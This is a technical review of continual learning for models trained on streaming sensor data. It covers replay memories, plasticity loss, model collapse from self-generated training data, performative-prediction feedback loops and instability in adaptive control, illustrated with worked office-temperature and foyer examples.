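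Their method, published in 2025, divides the memory into small units and fills one at a time. It favours images that a separate autoencoder reconstructs badly, on the assumption that these are new or half-forgotten. The program compares the unit it is filling with every earlier one using MMD, which measures how much two sets of data differ. If even the most similar earlier unit differs by more than a threshold, the program freezes the current unit and starts another. When the memory is full, it deletes one of the two most similar units.

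The researchers tested the method on four collections of small images, presenting two classes at a time. They scored the generated images by FID, which measures how far they are from real images, so lower is better. Their diffusion model averaged 54.1, compared with 84.7 for a diffusion model whose memory held a random sample. The average fell to 47.3 when the system could add diffusion models as the data changed. Two generative-replay methods scored above 100, but they used older kinds of generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

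Ye and Bors's results do not fully support their claim that their single diffusion model beat all the alternatives by a large margin. An autoencoder-based method they published in 2024 averaged 55.2 and beat the single diffusion model on two of the four collections. The choice of memory may therefore matter more than the switch to diffusion.

Faulty sensors could cause problems for this method. The autoencoder reconstructs a broken thermometer's readings badly, and they differ from everything in memory, so the program would tend to keep them. This preference for unusual readings would be useful during a real heating fault, but the program would have trouble telling the two cases apart. The researchers tested the method only on clean images.

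*Continual Unsupervised Generative Modelling via Online Optimal Transport* (Ye, Bors and Zhang) combines a short-term buffer of the newest data with a long-term memory. A sample starts a new long-term block if it is far enough from the representative sample of every existing block. The short-term buffer starts with most of the space and shrinks as the long-term memory grows. On a stream that lasts for years, this could leave few recent readings to train on when conditions have changed.

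### When a network can no longer learn

Even a model that remembers what it has learned can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave the first systematic demonstration of this in modern deep networks. Psychologists had described the effect in smaller networks around the turn of the century. The 2024 study trained networks on a long sequence of tasks built from ImageNet photographs, each of which required telling two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it did worse.

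In another test, a network continued training from its old weights as it received five new image classes at a time, until it had 100. Up to about 40 classes, it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same images. By the end, it was 5% less accurate.

Models lose the ability to learn partly because hidden units stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If an update changes the unit's incoming weights so that its input never exceeds the threshold, the gradient for those weights is also zero, and ordinary training can't reactivate the unit. Dohare and colleagues found that many units became inactive this way, others came to duplicate each other, and the weights kept growing.

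Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training. It tracks a usefulness score u for each unit:

u(new) = 0.99u + 0.01 × |output| × Σ|outgoing weights|

The program resets the lowest-scoring unit in a layer by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset does not disturb the network's current output. New units are exempt from replacement for a set number of updates because they would otherwise have the lowest scores. In the 100-class experiment, the program replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

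Simpler methods also helped. L2 regularization pulls all weights towards zero, and Shrink and Perturb also adds small random changes to them. Adam, dropout and normalization, all standard training techniques, made the problem worse.

How soon a sensor model would lose plasticity depends partly on how often it updates. Each ImageNet task, a pair of classes, took 3,000 updates, so 2,000 tasks took six million. An office model that updates after every ten-minute reading would take 114 years to reach that number, while a model that updates on every frame from a 25-frame-per-second camera would take less than three days. The comparison is rough, because how much the data changes probably matters too.

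Learning can break down even when the environment doesn't change. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. The data it learned from still changed, though, because it depended on the robot's own behaviour.

Later work found the same problem in a small language model. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) cites a test in which a single-layer model lost plasticity on an artificial language task. It also cites earlier experiments in which smaller networks lost plasticity sooner, and adds that a test with only eight tasks may be too short to reveal the loss, even in a small network.

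Restoring plasticity can cause forgetting. In a 2025 review, *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues point out that recent remedies for plasticity loss actively change how a network represents old tasks. Continual backpropagation could cause such forgetting in a model trained on a building's sensor data. If a unit responds only to summer conditions, its output is close to zero all winter. Its usefulness score keeps only 0.7% of its old value after 500 updates, so the program would soon rank the unit among the least useful and might erase it before summer returned. Dohare and colleagues' experiments would not have revealed this, because the 100-class test kept training on old classes and the pairs test measured only new learning. Replaying some summer days through the winter would keep the unit active.

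### Learning from data that never appear together

*Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a system that forgot nothing and kept its ability to learn would do worse than a model trained on all the data together, because some patterns are hard to find without seeing different data at the same time.

The office example suggests why. If the program saves one copy of the model after summer and another after winter, it keeps everything the model learned in each season. But for a sunny day in an empty office, the summer copy predicts a warming of 1.5°C and the winter copy 1.3°C. The model trained on both seasons together predicts 2.5°C, because only the combined data separate the effect of the sun from that of the people.

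Hess and colleagues tested the idea by randomly dividing image collections into four equal parts, so that there was no drift between them. They trained one network on the parts in sequence and saved a copy after each. They combined the internal codes from all the copies, which preserved everything the network had learned at any stage. A second network also trained in stages but could use all the data it had received so far. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each set of codes. The second network's codes gave consistently higher accuracy, whether the networks learned from labels or from images alone.

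This suggests that replay does more than prevent forgetting. On a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs, storing about 15% of the earlier data was enough to match the combined copies. Storing 30% closed about half of the remaining gap to the network that could use all the data. Distillation, which trains a network to stay close to its earlier outputs or codes without storing old data, only matched the combined copies.

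The experiments used medium-sized image networks, not generative models, and the researchers do not claim that this effect is as large as forgetting. They also expect the share of data that must be stored to vary between domains. If 15% were right for a building, the memory would need to hold about 55 days of readings after one year and 550 after ten. After ten years, a 30-day memory would hold less than 1% of the past, however well the program chose the days.

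## What happens when the model trains on its own output?

A system that has discarded most of its history can regenerate some of it, as the robots with generative replay did, but then it trains partly on its own output. Over many rounds this can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety. Researchers use the term for several different failures. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) lists error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few kinds, output that becomes uniform, and artefacts that each round amplifies.

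Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematical models and from image or text datasets whose real distribution stays fixed, so it only partly applies to a live stream.

### How generated values enter a sensor archive

A model most commonly ends up training on its own output through gap-filling. When a sensor drops out, a generative model of the readings is a natural source for the missing values (the GAN in *The Heart* also fills gaps, but apparently doesn't store the results). An hour's outage in the office made the self-generated share α about 4% for that day. The share can be much higher for particular conditions. If the thermometer tends to fail above 30°C, nearly all the archived readings above that temperature come from the model.

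Denoising is harder to spot, because every stored value starts as a real reading. Suppose the sensor's typical error is r, and according to the model the true temperature varies around an average m with a spread of s. The best single estimate of the true temperature then lies part of the way from the average to the reading:

stored value = m + [s²/(s² + r²)]·(reading − m)

These estimates vary less than the true temperature does. If the next model learns its spread, s, from them, s shrinks, and the program smooths the next day's readings even more. With a true spread of 1.5°C and a sensor error of 0.5°C, s settles at a tolerable 1.40°C. With a sensor error of 1°C, s is below 0.2°C after ten rounds and still shrinking, even though fresh readings arrived every day.

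Generative replay deliberately adds generated data to the training set. A microphone can also record sound that the system plays, or a camera can film its display, and the archive then holds a real recording of the model's output.

In 1969 the composer Alvin Lucier made *I Am Sitting in a Room* by recording his voice, playing the tape back in the room while re-recording it, and repeating this until the words became tones that depended on the room and the equipment. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) used the piece as an analogy for self-training in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*. They trained each generation of a diffusion model from scratch on images from the previous one. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable but turned into repetitive templates, whereas pictures from a small part of ImageNet lost most of their recognisable objects within five rounds.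 Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to how compressible the data are. Office temperatures are probably closer to the digits in compressibility, so a collapsing sensor model might keep producing believable readings that repeat a few ordinary days.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The office model, whose two weights are an average of 21°C and a spread of 1.5°C, shows why variety disappears. Suppose no real readings arrive, so each night the program draws 144 values from the model, calculates their average and variance, and uses these to define the next model.

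By chance, the variance of 144 samples typically differs from the model's by about 12%. The standard formula, which divides by n − 1, is correct on average, but the model's variance still tends to shrink over many nights. Each night's retraining multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 12% gain does not make up for a 12% loss, since 1.12 × 0.88 is 0.986.

In a typical run, the spread falls to 1.06°C after 100 nights, 0.42°C after a year and less than 0.05°C after 1,000 nights. Rare values disappear first. After 100 nights, one value in 440 is more than 3°C above the model's average, down from one in 44. The average also drifts by about a degree in that time, because no real readings correct it.

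Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that when a bell curve in any number of dimensions is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its expected spread shrinks towards zero by at least a fixed percentage per round. Larger samples slow the shrinkage but don't stop it. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) reaches a similar result for a broader mathematical model, in which a generator trained only on its own output ends up producing a single value, determined by chance.

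### How much real data keeps retraining stable?

Bertrand and colleagues then mixed real data back in. In their set-up, each round starts from the previous weights and trains on the whole original dataset plus λ generated samples for every real one. They proved that retraining is locally stable if

λ(1 + Lε/c) < 1/2

"Locally stable" means that if the weights start close enough to the best ones, repeated retraining brings them back. The other symbols describe the model:

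- ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best match this type of model could achieve with unlimited data.
- c is the smallest curvature of the average log-likelihood at the best weights. (The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data.) If c is small, some changes to the weights barely affect the fit.
- L limits how much that curvature can differ between two data points a given distance apart.

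If a type of model can match the data almost perfectly, ε is close to zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2. This means fewer than one generated sample for every two real ones, or a self-generated share α below 1/3. If Lε/c were 1, λ would have to stay below 1/4 and α below 1/5.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With unlimited samples, refitting the office model's average gives (true average + λ × old average)/(1 + λ), so each round multiplies any error by λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, the condition fails, but the error still falls by 10% every round. A second theorem covers finite datasets and shows that, under further assumptions, the weights stay near the best ones with high probability.

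Bertrand and colleagues tested diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces. On CIFAR-10, retraining was stable for every λ from 0 to 1, so up to half of the training data could be the model's own output. On FFHQ, it was stable only for λ below 0.5. This threshold is close to the theorem's limit, but the agreement may be a coincidence because L, ε and c are not known for networks like these. Every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse.

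At λ = 1, the FID score on the faces could diverge, even though the samples looked about as good as those from a model retrained on real images. An operator who only looked at samples could therefore miss early damage.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Many early experiments on model collapse replaced the whole training set with generated data at every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with accumulation, which keeps the original real data and adds each round's generated data to it. Neither method added new real data.

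For linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's noisy output, the difference has an exact formula. Taking the first model's test error as 1, the error of the nth model is

replacing: n

accumulating: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

When data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool, so its noise adds 1/n² as much to the squared error as it would if the batch replaced the pool. The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By the hundredth model, the squared error is 100 times the original if each batch replaces the last, and 1.63 times the original if the batches accumulate.

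Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million weights trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the earlier data with generated stories raised the test loss, whereas adding generated stories to the earlier data kept the loss the same or lowered it. Because adding data also makes the datasets larger, they ran a control that trained the replacement models on equally large sets of purely generated stories. Those models still got worse, but more slowly.

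The error of a diffusion model of molecule shapes also stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of training on accumulated data. But for an autoencoder trained on faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost small details such as glasses. A bounded error in a simple model therefore does not guarantee that a larger model will keep rare features.

### When new real readings keep arriving

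*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a situation closer to a sensor archive. A pool of data grows in batches, each mixing new real samples with the model's own, without labels. After each batch, the program refits a bell curve to the entire pool.

They proved that the model converges to the true distribution exactly when this sum grows without limit:

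Σ (1 − αₜ)·(nₜ/Nₜ)

Here αₜ is the self-generated share of batch t, nₜ is the size of that batch, and Nₜ is the size of the pool after that batch is added. Each term is the fraction of the pool that consists of newly arrived real data. If all batches are the same size, nₜ/Nₜ falls roughly as 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Any fixed α below 1 is therefore enough for convergence. The real share can even fall to zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) works, but 1/√t falls too fast.

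Convergence can be extremely slow, though. The table shows how the mean squared error of the model's average falls as the pool size N grows.

| Self-generated share α | Error falls in proportion to | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1/N | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | (ln N)/N | Slightly more than 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.99 | 1/N^0.02 | About 10¹⁵ times |

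These figures are for the squared error. Halving the typical error in degrees at α = 0.9 would take 1,024 times as much data.

The rate changes at one half because it depends on whichever of two errors shrinks more slowly. Sampling noise in the pool averages out as 1/N. Generated samples reproduce an early mistake in the model's average and only real samples dilute it, so its square falls as 1/N^(2(1−α)), where α is the generated share of each batch. When α is more than one half, the early mistake fades more slowly than the noise. Hardt derived the same exponent for language models that retrain on a growing pool of text.

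Filling in 4% of the office's readings barely matters by this measure. But if 90% to 95% of a pool of a million samples were filled in, an operator who could pick out the real ones and train only on them would reduce the squared error to about a thousandth.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with unlabelled mixtures. For every α below 1, the model's FID stayed better than at the start, and it improved faster when α was smaller. At α = 0.25, the FID curve ran almost parallel to the one for purely real data. When α was large, the improvement stopped after some rounds, which the theory does not predict. The researchers suggest that their simple training method may be responsible.

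### Why 3% was enough to damage Stable Diffusion

In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator, for five rounds on 900 images of faces, using different mixtures of real images and the model's own output. Even in the mildest mixture, where 30 of the 900 images (3.3%) came from the model, the faces it generated were badly distorted by the fifth round. A control trained only on real faces showed no damage.

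With 30 generated images to 870 real ones, λ is about 0.03, far below the limit in Bertrand and colleagues' stability theorem. Several differences in set-up help to explain the conflict. In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, new real samples keep arriving and the pool keeps growing, so mistakes gradually fade. Bohacek and Farid used only 900 images a round and trained on each one, including the generated faces, 50 times. Bertrand and colleagues had 70,000 real faces and made about 20 passes. The stability theorem also requires the starting weights to be close to the best ones for the data, and a general-purpose image generator's weights may be far from the best ones for 900 portraits.

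How fast a model collapses also depends on whether its errors are random or biased. The average of samples from a bell curve is as likely to be too high as too low, but a diffusion model can put the same flaw into every image. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats the change in weights from round to round as a random walk, found that biased estimation speeds up collapse. Bohacek and Farid had noticed that generated faces had higher contrast and stronger colours than real ones. They tried matching the colours to real photographs and, separately, replacing the worst images, but neither prevented collapse in tests that used only generated data.

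These differences don't fully explain the collapse. The all-real control followed the same schedule, so a small dataset with many passes cannot be the whole cause. The model also collapsed by the fifth round at every share of generated data from 3.3% to 100%, whereas in the theorems the damage depends heavily on that share. Bohacek and Farid leave the cause open. Their result is better evidence about repeatedly fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset than about a general 3% threshold. A live system with a short memory window could easily be closer to their experiment than to an ever-growing pool.

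Retraining on real images partly repaired a model that had trained on 25% generated faces. After five more rounds with only real images, its FID returned to the original level, but some of the faces it generated were still distorted.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, which is a much milder failure than collapse. For example, if 0.1% of an office's temperature archive came from a faulty generator whose readings were always 5°C too high, the average would stay 0.005°C too high however many readings arrived, an error nobody in the office would notice.

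### Why drift works against accumulation

Accumulation protects a model by keeping old real data in its training set, but this helps only while those data still describe the world. World drift is a reason to use a short memory window, but the results on model collapse are a reason to train on everything collected so far, which *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls full-history retraining.

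Suppose the office's true average temperature rises steadily and the program keeps every reading. Even if all the data is real, the pool's average rises only half as much, because old readings count as much as new ones. If the model generates a share α of each batch, the pool's average rises by only (1 − α)/(2 − α) of the true rise, which is 9% at α = 0.9. After the office warms by 2°C, the model's average has risen by only 0.18°C, and the gap keeps growing as the office warms.

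The alternative is to refit the model to each new batch and discard the previous one. Since the generated readings centre on the old average m, the update becomes

m(new) = m + (1 − α)(measured average − m)

apart from sampling noise. This is the familiar update rule with a gain of g = 1 − α, so self-generated data slow the model down in the same way as a low learning rate. If the true average moves by d per batch, the gap just before each refit settles at d/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, the model trails by ten steps.

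The sampling noise also builds up. A batch of B independent readings with a spread of σ adds a variance of σ²/B to the average, and the generated readings carry over α² of the variance from the previous round. The total V therefore satisfies V = α²V + σ²/B, which gives

V = σ²/[B(1 − α²)]

When generated readings make up 90% of each batch (α = 0.9), the variance of the model's estimate is 5.3 times what an equally large batch of real readings would give, but only about half what the real tenth would give alone. The generated readings carry imprecise information from earlier batches, which reduces noise but increases lag.

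He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out how best to use that memory when the world does not change. Each of their rounds combines a new real batch with samples from the previous model and discards everything older. If there are q real samples for each generated one, the best weight for the real batch as a whole is

w = [√(q² + 4q) − q]/2

With equal amounts of real and generated data, the weight on the real data, w, is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With nine generated samples for every real one, w is 0.28, whereas simply mixing the data would give the real samples a weight of 0.1.

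The answer changes when the true average drifts. Suppose it rises by 0.05°C a day, the readings have a spread of 1.5°C, and a program adds 1,296 generated readings to each day's 144 measured ones. All figures in the table are in °C.

| Weight on measured readings | Lag | Sampling noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (simple mixing) | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.508 |
| 0.28 (best for a fixed world) | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.189 |
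| 1 (generated readings dropped) | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.135 |

Dropping the generated readings gives the noisiest average but the lowest combined error of the three. A weight of about two thirds would reduce the error slightly further, to 0.117. Real readings ten minutes apart are not independent, so the actual noise would be larger. If the drift were slower, the generated readings would be more useful.

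A neural generator that trains on its own output may have worse problems than lag. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes diffusion models trained without labels over repeated rounds, each using a mix of fresh data and samples from the latest model. When 90% of the mix was self-generated, the distribution progressively spread out, unlike the bell curve, which shrank. The distribution stayed stable when the self-generated share was 10%.

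In Hardt's analysis, a mistake in the starting model fades much faster if the program discards old data than if it keeps everything. With α = 0.9 and old data discarded, less than 0.003% of the mistake remains after 100 rounds. If the program keeps everything and the first dataset is as large as each later batch, about two thirds remains. The calculation assumes unlimited samples and a fixed real distribution.

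Hardt also examined a changing environment, for models whose predictions influence their later data. If that influence is weak enough, the effect of the starting model still fades with retraining, but the model may not settle on a single set of predictions. If the environment repeats in a cycle, the model settles into a cycle too. The same mathematics applies to the bell-curve model with α = 0.9 and nightly refits, which would reproduce a yearly temperature cycle almost in full, about nine days late, but shrink a weekly cycle to 12% of its size. If the office cooled by 3°C every weekend, most of that pattern would be missing from the generated readings.

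Experiments on self-training under drift mostly concern classifiers, which train on the labels they predict for real inputs. Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, explain that a shift widens the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so wrong predictions can pass as reliable labels. They smoothed the labels using the model's predictions over time, which improved performance by 8% to 16%. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that labels one small batch and updates the classifier before labeling the next, so that errors from an outdated model don't spread through the whole dataset. In both methods the inputs are always real, so they carry information about the shift that a model training on generated readings lacks.

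### Tagging generated values

Most of the conflict goes away if the archive records which values are generated. The program can then leave them out of training and choose the memory window for the measured readings based only on drift and noise. Turgeman and Tirer assume unlabelled mixtures because detecting generated content on the web is unreliable, but a sensor system's program can tag each generated value when it writes it to the archive.

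A useful tag records whether a value was measured, filled in, denoised or replayed, and which version of the model produced it. For denoised values, the archive also needs the original reading, because it can't be recovered from the denoised value alone once the model has changed. For networks that require a complete table as input, the program can still fill the gaps, as long as it calculates the loss only on measured entries.

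Tags are also useful when an operator wants to train on generated data. The weighting method of He and colleagues requires the program to tell real data from generated data, and they show that for estimating an average, simple mixing never gives the best weight. With generative replay, a program can use the tags to cap the share of self-generated data and avoid training on copies of copies.

Tagging will miss some generated values. A sensor's software may smooth readings or fill gaps before they reach the archive. A microphone may pick up sound from the system itself, and that recording is a real measurement. To mark the affected stretch, the program needs a log of what the system played and when. Tags also cannot replace missing readings. If the thermometer fails whenever the office is above 30°C, removing the model's guesses leaves no readings above that temperature, and only a sensor that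 works in the heat can supply them.

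## What happens when the model changes what its sensors read?

Tags can mark every value a model generated, but not the genuine readings it caused. For example, if a display in a foyer gets brighter when the model predicts a crowd, and the brightness draws people in, the foyer's sensors count real visitors.

A robot can influence its data by choosing where to go. Suppose it prefers rooms it predicts well. Its prediction error is 0.9 in the corridor and 1.0 in the kitchen, and each visit to a room cuts the error there by 10%. It goes to the corridor first, which lowers that error further, so it never visits the kitchen. After 20 visits, the error is 0.11 in the corridor and still 1.0 in the kitchen.

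### The smallest loop

For the foyer, let x be the number of visitors per hour who would come without the display, and m the number the model predicts. The loop gain k is the number of extra visitors who come for each additional one the model predicts. The sensor then reads x + k·m, and the usual update becomes

m(new) = m + g(x + k·m − m)

The estimate stops changing at m = x/(1 − k). Each update multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − g(1 − k), so the estimate settles there only if g(1 − k) is between 0 and 2. The table shows the result for x = 20 and g = 0.1.

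| Loop gain k | Settled estimate | Updates to halve the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 69 |
| 1 | None: rises by 2 per update | – |
| 1.1 | None: rises faster and faster | – |

At k = 0.9, the model predicts 200 visitors and the sensor counts 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200. The prediction error is zero, although only 20 people would have come without the display. A larger network or longer training can't correct this, because there is no error to learn from. With nightly updates, the estimate takes more than two months to get halfway from 20 to 200, so an operator could easily mistake the rise for world drift.

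In practice, a runaway ends when the display reaches full brightness or the foyer is full. The loop can still be very sensitive when k is below 1. For example, raising k from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the settled estimate from 200 to 400.

The loop gain is negative when a higher prediction leads to a lower reading. Suppose the sun would heat an office to 8°C above its target, and the controller cools it by 3°C for every degree of excess the model predicts. If the model predicts an excess of m, the sensor reads 8 − 3m, so k = −3 and the estimate should settle at 2°C. But with g = 0.6, g(1 − k) is 2.4, and an estimate that starts at 0 goes to 4.8, −1.9, 7.5 and −5.7, moving further from 2°C each time. The estimate settles if g is below 0.5, and g = 0.25 reaches 2°C in one update. If the cooling takes effect one reading late, the limit on g falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Even when the loop is stable, the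 model underestimates the sun's effect by 6°C.

Generated values in the training archive make the model take longer to settle, but it still settles at the true x. They dilute the real data, whereas in the foyer the model's effect is added to the real data.

### When does repeated retraining settle?

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem as a two-step cycle: engineers fit a model to the current data, and putting it to use changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this cycle settles. They make three assumptions about the loss and about D(θ), the data that result from using a model with weights θ:

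- **Sensitivity.** Changing the weights by some distance moves D(θ) by at most ε times that distance. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss changes at most β times as much as the weights or the data do.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.

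If the engineers refit the model completely in each round, it converges to a single stable point whenever

ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. In the foyer, with the loss ½(reading − m)², both β and γ are 1 and ε is the size of k, so the condition holds when k is between −1 and 1. The overheated office doesn't meet it. A complete refit each round would triple the error there, but small updates still converge. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for gradient updates is stricter and would require k to be between −0.5 and 0.5 in these examples, although any k below 1 works if g is small enough. A system may therefore be stable even if it fails the published conditions.

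Even so, the theorem for complete refits needs all three of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case without strong convexity in which the weight flips between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the model's influence. Deep networks aren't strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The version for finite data also needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of values in each example, which makes it useless for a building with 4,800 sensors.

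Lee and Zrnic showed that if a share w of the data doesn't respond to the model, ε only has to be below γ/[(1 − w)β]. With w = 0.5, complete refits would converge as long as the loop gain is below 2.

Hardt showed that a penalty on large predictions can control positive feedback of any strength. With a penalty of strength δ, complete refits of the foyer model settle at

m = x/(1 + δ − k)

provided that k is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. At k = 1.5 the unpenalised estimate runs away, but with δ = 1 it settles at 40. The number is still wrong, and Hardt's point is that retraining can preserve the relative sizes of the undisturbed values instead. If a foyer would attract 20 visitors and a café 10, and k is 0.9 in both, the unpenalised estimates settle at 200 and 100.

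The ranking can fail if the places respond differently. With k = 0.5 in the foyer and 0.9 in the café, the estimates settle at 40 and 100, which wrongly puts the café first. A heavy penalty of δ = 9 reduces them to 2.1 and 1.1, and multiplying by 1 + δ gives 21 and 11, close to the true values. This works because smaller predictions dim the displays, which then attract fewer extra people.

### A stable model may not be the best one

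A model at a stable point is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads comes up 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points.

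Retraining settles at a forecast of 64.3% heads, which is accurate because the coin then lands heads 64.3% of the time. The average squared error is 0.230. A forecast of 75% raises the chance of heads only to 67.5%, so it is off by 7.5 points, but the average squared error falls to 0.225. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs its inaccuracy. Similarly, a building model could reduce its error by keeping the building in states that are easy to predict, whether or not they are comfortable.

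Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between the two solutions is at most proportional to ε/γ, so they are close together when the influence is weak. Finding the optimal one is harder, because the loss may no longer be bowl-shaped once the data change with the weights. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the loss is still bowl-shaped if γ is greater than 2εβ and the data meet a further condition on how distributions from different models combine. In the coin example, this means a feedback strength below 0.5.

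Sensor readings can also mislead when the sensors cover only part of the area the model affects. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's effect on its sample from its effect on the whole population. In the paper's worst case, the predictions come true in the sample but not in the population. For example, a display might draw people into a well-monitored foyer from upper floors that have few sensors. The readings would then match a forecast of a busier building even if nobody new had come in. The paper's error bounds imply a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

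### Losing variety without generated data

Most of this theory concerns models that return one prediction, but part of Hardt's analysis covers models that return probabilities over several outcomes. It assumes that the model's log-odds (the logarithms of the ratios between its probabilities) shift the real log-odds in proportion. With a loop gain of k, retraining settles where each ratio between two probabilities equals the value it would have without the model's influence, raised to the power 1/(1 − k).

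Suppose a foyer would be quiet 70% of the time, busy 20% and crowded 10%. At k = 0.5, the power is 2, and the probabilities settle at 90.7%, 7.4% and 1.9%. At k = 0.9, the foyer is busy or crowded in fewer than one reading in 250,000. A negative k has the opposite effect. At k = −0.5, the share of crowded readings rises from 10% to 16%.

This resembles model collapse, but every reading is real, and the foyer itself has become less varied. Generated samples would match current readings perfectly. The example depends on the assumption about log-odds, which Hardt chose to make the mathematics tractable. The analysis includes no measurements from any physical system.

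### Good control can prevent learning

Engineers met similar loops decades earlier in adaptive control, in which a controller estimates unknown properties of a machine while running it. A controller that keeps an office at exactly 21°C leaves little variation from which to learn how the office responds to heating. To guarantee that the estimates converge to the true values, the inputs need persistent excitation, meaning that they keep varying in every direction that matters to the weights. For a linear model with a vector of inputs φ, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the condition as

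Σφφᵀ ≥ cI over every stretch of T readings

for some fixed T and some c above zero, where I is the identity matrix.

The office model that predicted warming from sunshine and occupancy fails this condition in winter, when many pairs of weights fit the readings equally well.

The condition also gets harder to meet as models grow. A linear model with one output and a million weights needs at least a million sufficiently different readings in each stretch, which takes at least 19 years at one reading every ten minutes.

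According to *A Historical Perspective*, a controller can track its target without learning the true weights, and engineers can't generally guarantee persistent excitation while the controller is running. Controllers therefore commonly perform well with wrong weights, which causes no trouble until something disturbs the system.

### Slow drift and sudden bursts

Disturbances such as sensor noise can make the weights drift without limit even when the machine doesn't change. Suppose that after each reading, a controller raises its gain (how strongly it reacts to errors) by 0.001 times the squared error. If the sensor noise is typically 0.5°C, the squared error averages at least 0.25 even in a perfectly controlled room. With a reading every ten minutes, the gain rises by at least 13 in a year, and eventually the controller overreacts to every reading.

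Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues found this kind of drift in the leading algorithms of the time (*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, 1983). They simulated a machine that, like real machines, had fast internal dynamics missing from the controller's model. In one run, the target was zero and the sensor had a constant disturbance of 3. The output stayed at a non-zero error for a long time while one of the controller's weights kept growing, and then the system became unstable.

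A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance would make the system last about four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. In a note published with the journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), an editor wrote that the paper had "spurred much discussion" among control researchers for years. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this kind of slow instability as a new phenomenon, unknown in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

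Drift can also produce bursts, in which a system behaves well for a long time, then swings wildly and recovers. Brian Anderson analysed them in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Åström's slides, *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduce the problem to a system whose next output is the sum of 1.5 times the current output, the control signal, and a constant disturbance of 0.9. The controller's model omits the disturbance and has one weight to learn, whose correct value is 1.5.

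With a target of 1, the output settles at exactly 1 but the weight settles at 2.4, because the excess makes up for the missing push. A small deviation in the output then changes sign and shrinks by only about 10% at each step. If the push were 1.0, the weight would move towards 2.5 and deviations would no longer die out. The output would begin to swing, giving the controller the varied data it had lacked. The weight would then move back towards 1.5, the output would settle, and the weight would slowly start to rise again.

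Åström also shows that sensor noise alone can cause bursts, because the updates carry the noise into the controller's weights. In his simplest example, the output takes extreme values far more often than it would under a normal distribution, and its variance is infinite above a certain noise level. A year without an incident is therefore weak evidence that such a system is stable.

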